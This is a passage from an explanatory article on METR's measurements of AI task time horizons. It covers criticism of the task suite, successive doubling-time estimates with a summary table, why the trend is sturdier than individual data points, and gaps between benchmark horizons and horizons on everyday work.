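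Another critic pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Those tasks mattered most for the leading models of 2025, whose horizons were mostly in that range. If a model always passes or always fails each task, a 50% success rate on 14 unrelated tasks has a standard error of 13 percentage points. The critic also noted that METR had published short descriptions of the tasks, so a developer could train for them, perhaps without meaning to.

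METR largely accepts the point about numbers. Kwa wrote that the suite had been large enough at first but that its size was becoming a problem, and that long tasks are very expensive to build and to time. METR then added the tasks in version 1.1, but new models soon became too capable for those too. When it published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kwa's main reply, though, was that the paper's purpose was to estimate the long-run trend, and that the exact horizon of any one model had never been the important result.

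### A forecast that was too slow

That trend is a claim about the future, so later models can test it. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates were faster:

| Published | Basis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, METR | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months |
| August 2025, Greenblatt | Models from 2025 | about 4.4 months |
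| January 2026, METR | Models since 2023, larger suite | 4.3 months (95% interval 3.5 to 5.3) |
| January 2026, METR | Models since 2024, larger suite | 2.9 months |
| November 2026, METR | Largely software tasks, some new and longer | about 3.6 months |

The August figure comes from *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, in which Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress that year had been somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps. The latest figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

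The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to roughly 7 hours by November 2026, about a quarter of the 27 hours METR reported. Reaching 27 hours in those twenty months required a doubling every 4.2 months. The comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but no plausible difference between the task suites would make the seven-month rate fit. METR correctly predicted that growth would continue but underestimated its speed. By extrapolating the original trend, it had expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 27 hours in November 2026 to 167 hours by about September 2027.

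A single noisy result can also make a good forecast look bad. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. METR then published its 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. Less than two months after making the forecast, Cotra (2026) judged it much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who had by then joined METR, did not take the 12 hours literally. The January forecast now looks better than it did in March, because the November figure of 27 hours is close to the original median with a month of the year left. But that figure comes from different tasks, so it can't establish whether the forecast was right.

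### Why the trend is firmer than the points

The doubling time depends on ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change it. If all of METR's human times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would still be right.

An error in one model's horizon has little effect on a doubling time estimated over a long period. Six years at seven months per doubling makes 10.3 doublings. If the last horizon was really half the reported figure, there were 9.3 doublings, one every 7.7 months; if it was twice the figure, there were 11.3, one every 6.4 months. Either error changes the doubling time by only about 10%, and fitting a trend line through many models reduces the effect further. This is also why it hardly matters, as Kwa points out, whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

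Over a short period, the same error changes the estimated doubling time far more. A horizon that doubles every four months doubles three times in a year. If the last horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the true number of doublings is two or four, and the doubling time is six months or three. The evidence that horizons grow exponentially is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate in the past year.

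ErnestScribbler's reanalysis fits this account. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people's times would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But all of those variations used the same tasks, which is an easier test of the trend than using new ones. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, from 165 days to 131.

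Errors that grow with task length would also distort the trend. Suppose METR's estimates are accurate for one-hour tasks but double the true time for ten-hour tasks. Recent models' time horizons would then be overstated and older models' would not, so growth would look too fast. Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that this could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, because most of the longest tasks have no human times. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short and growth look too slow. Outsiders can't test this with the public files, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data.

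### Horizons on other kinds of work

A horizon also depends on the kind of work. Using the same method in other fields, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at its screen. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly follow the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no relationship between price and a model's chance of success. Kwa has no explanation for that result. Even within software, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messier tasks.

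Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the METR-style figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The METR-style figures are extrapolations from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, not measurements by METR, and the extrapolation adds an error of unknown size. Still, the alternative curves Barry tried changed 80% horizons by a factor of two at most, so the choice of curve can't explain a 33-fold gap. Much of the gap probably reflects a real difference between tidy tasks and everyday research.

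METR's November update began to test that difference directly, with tasks that require judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.
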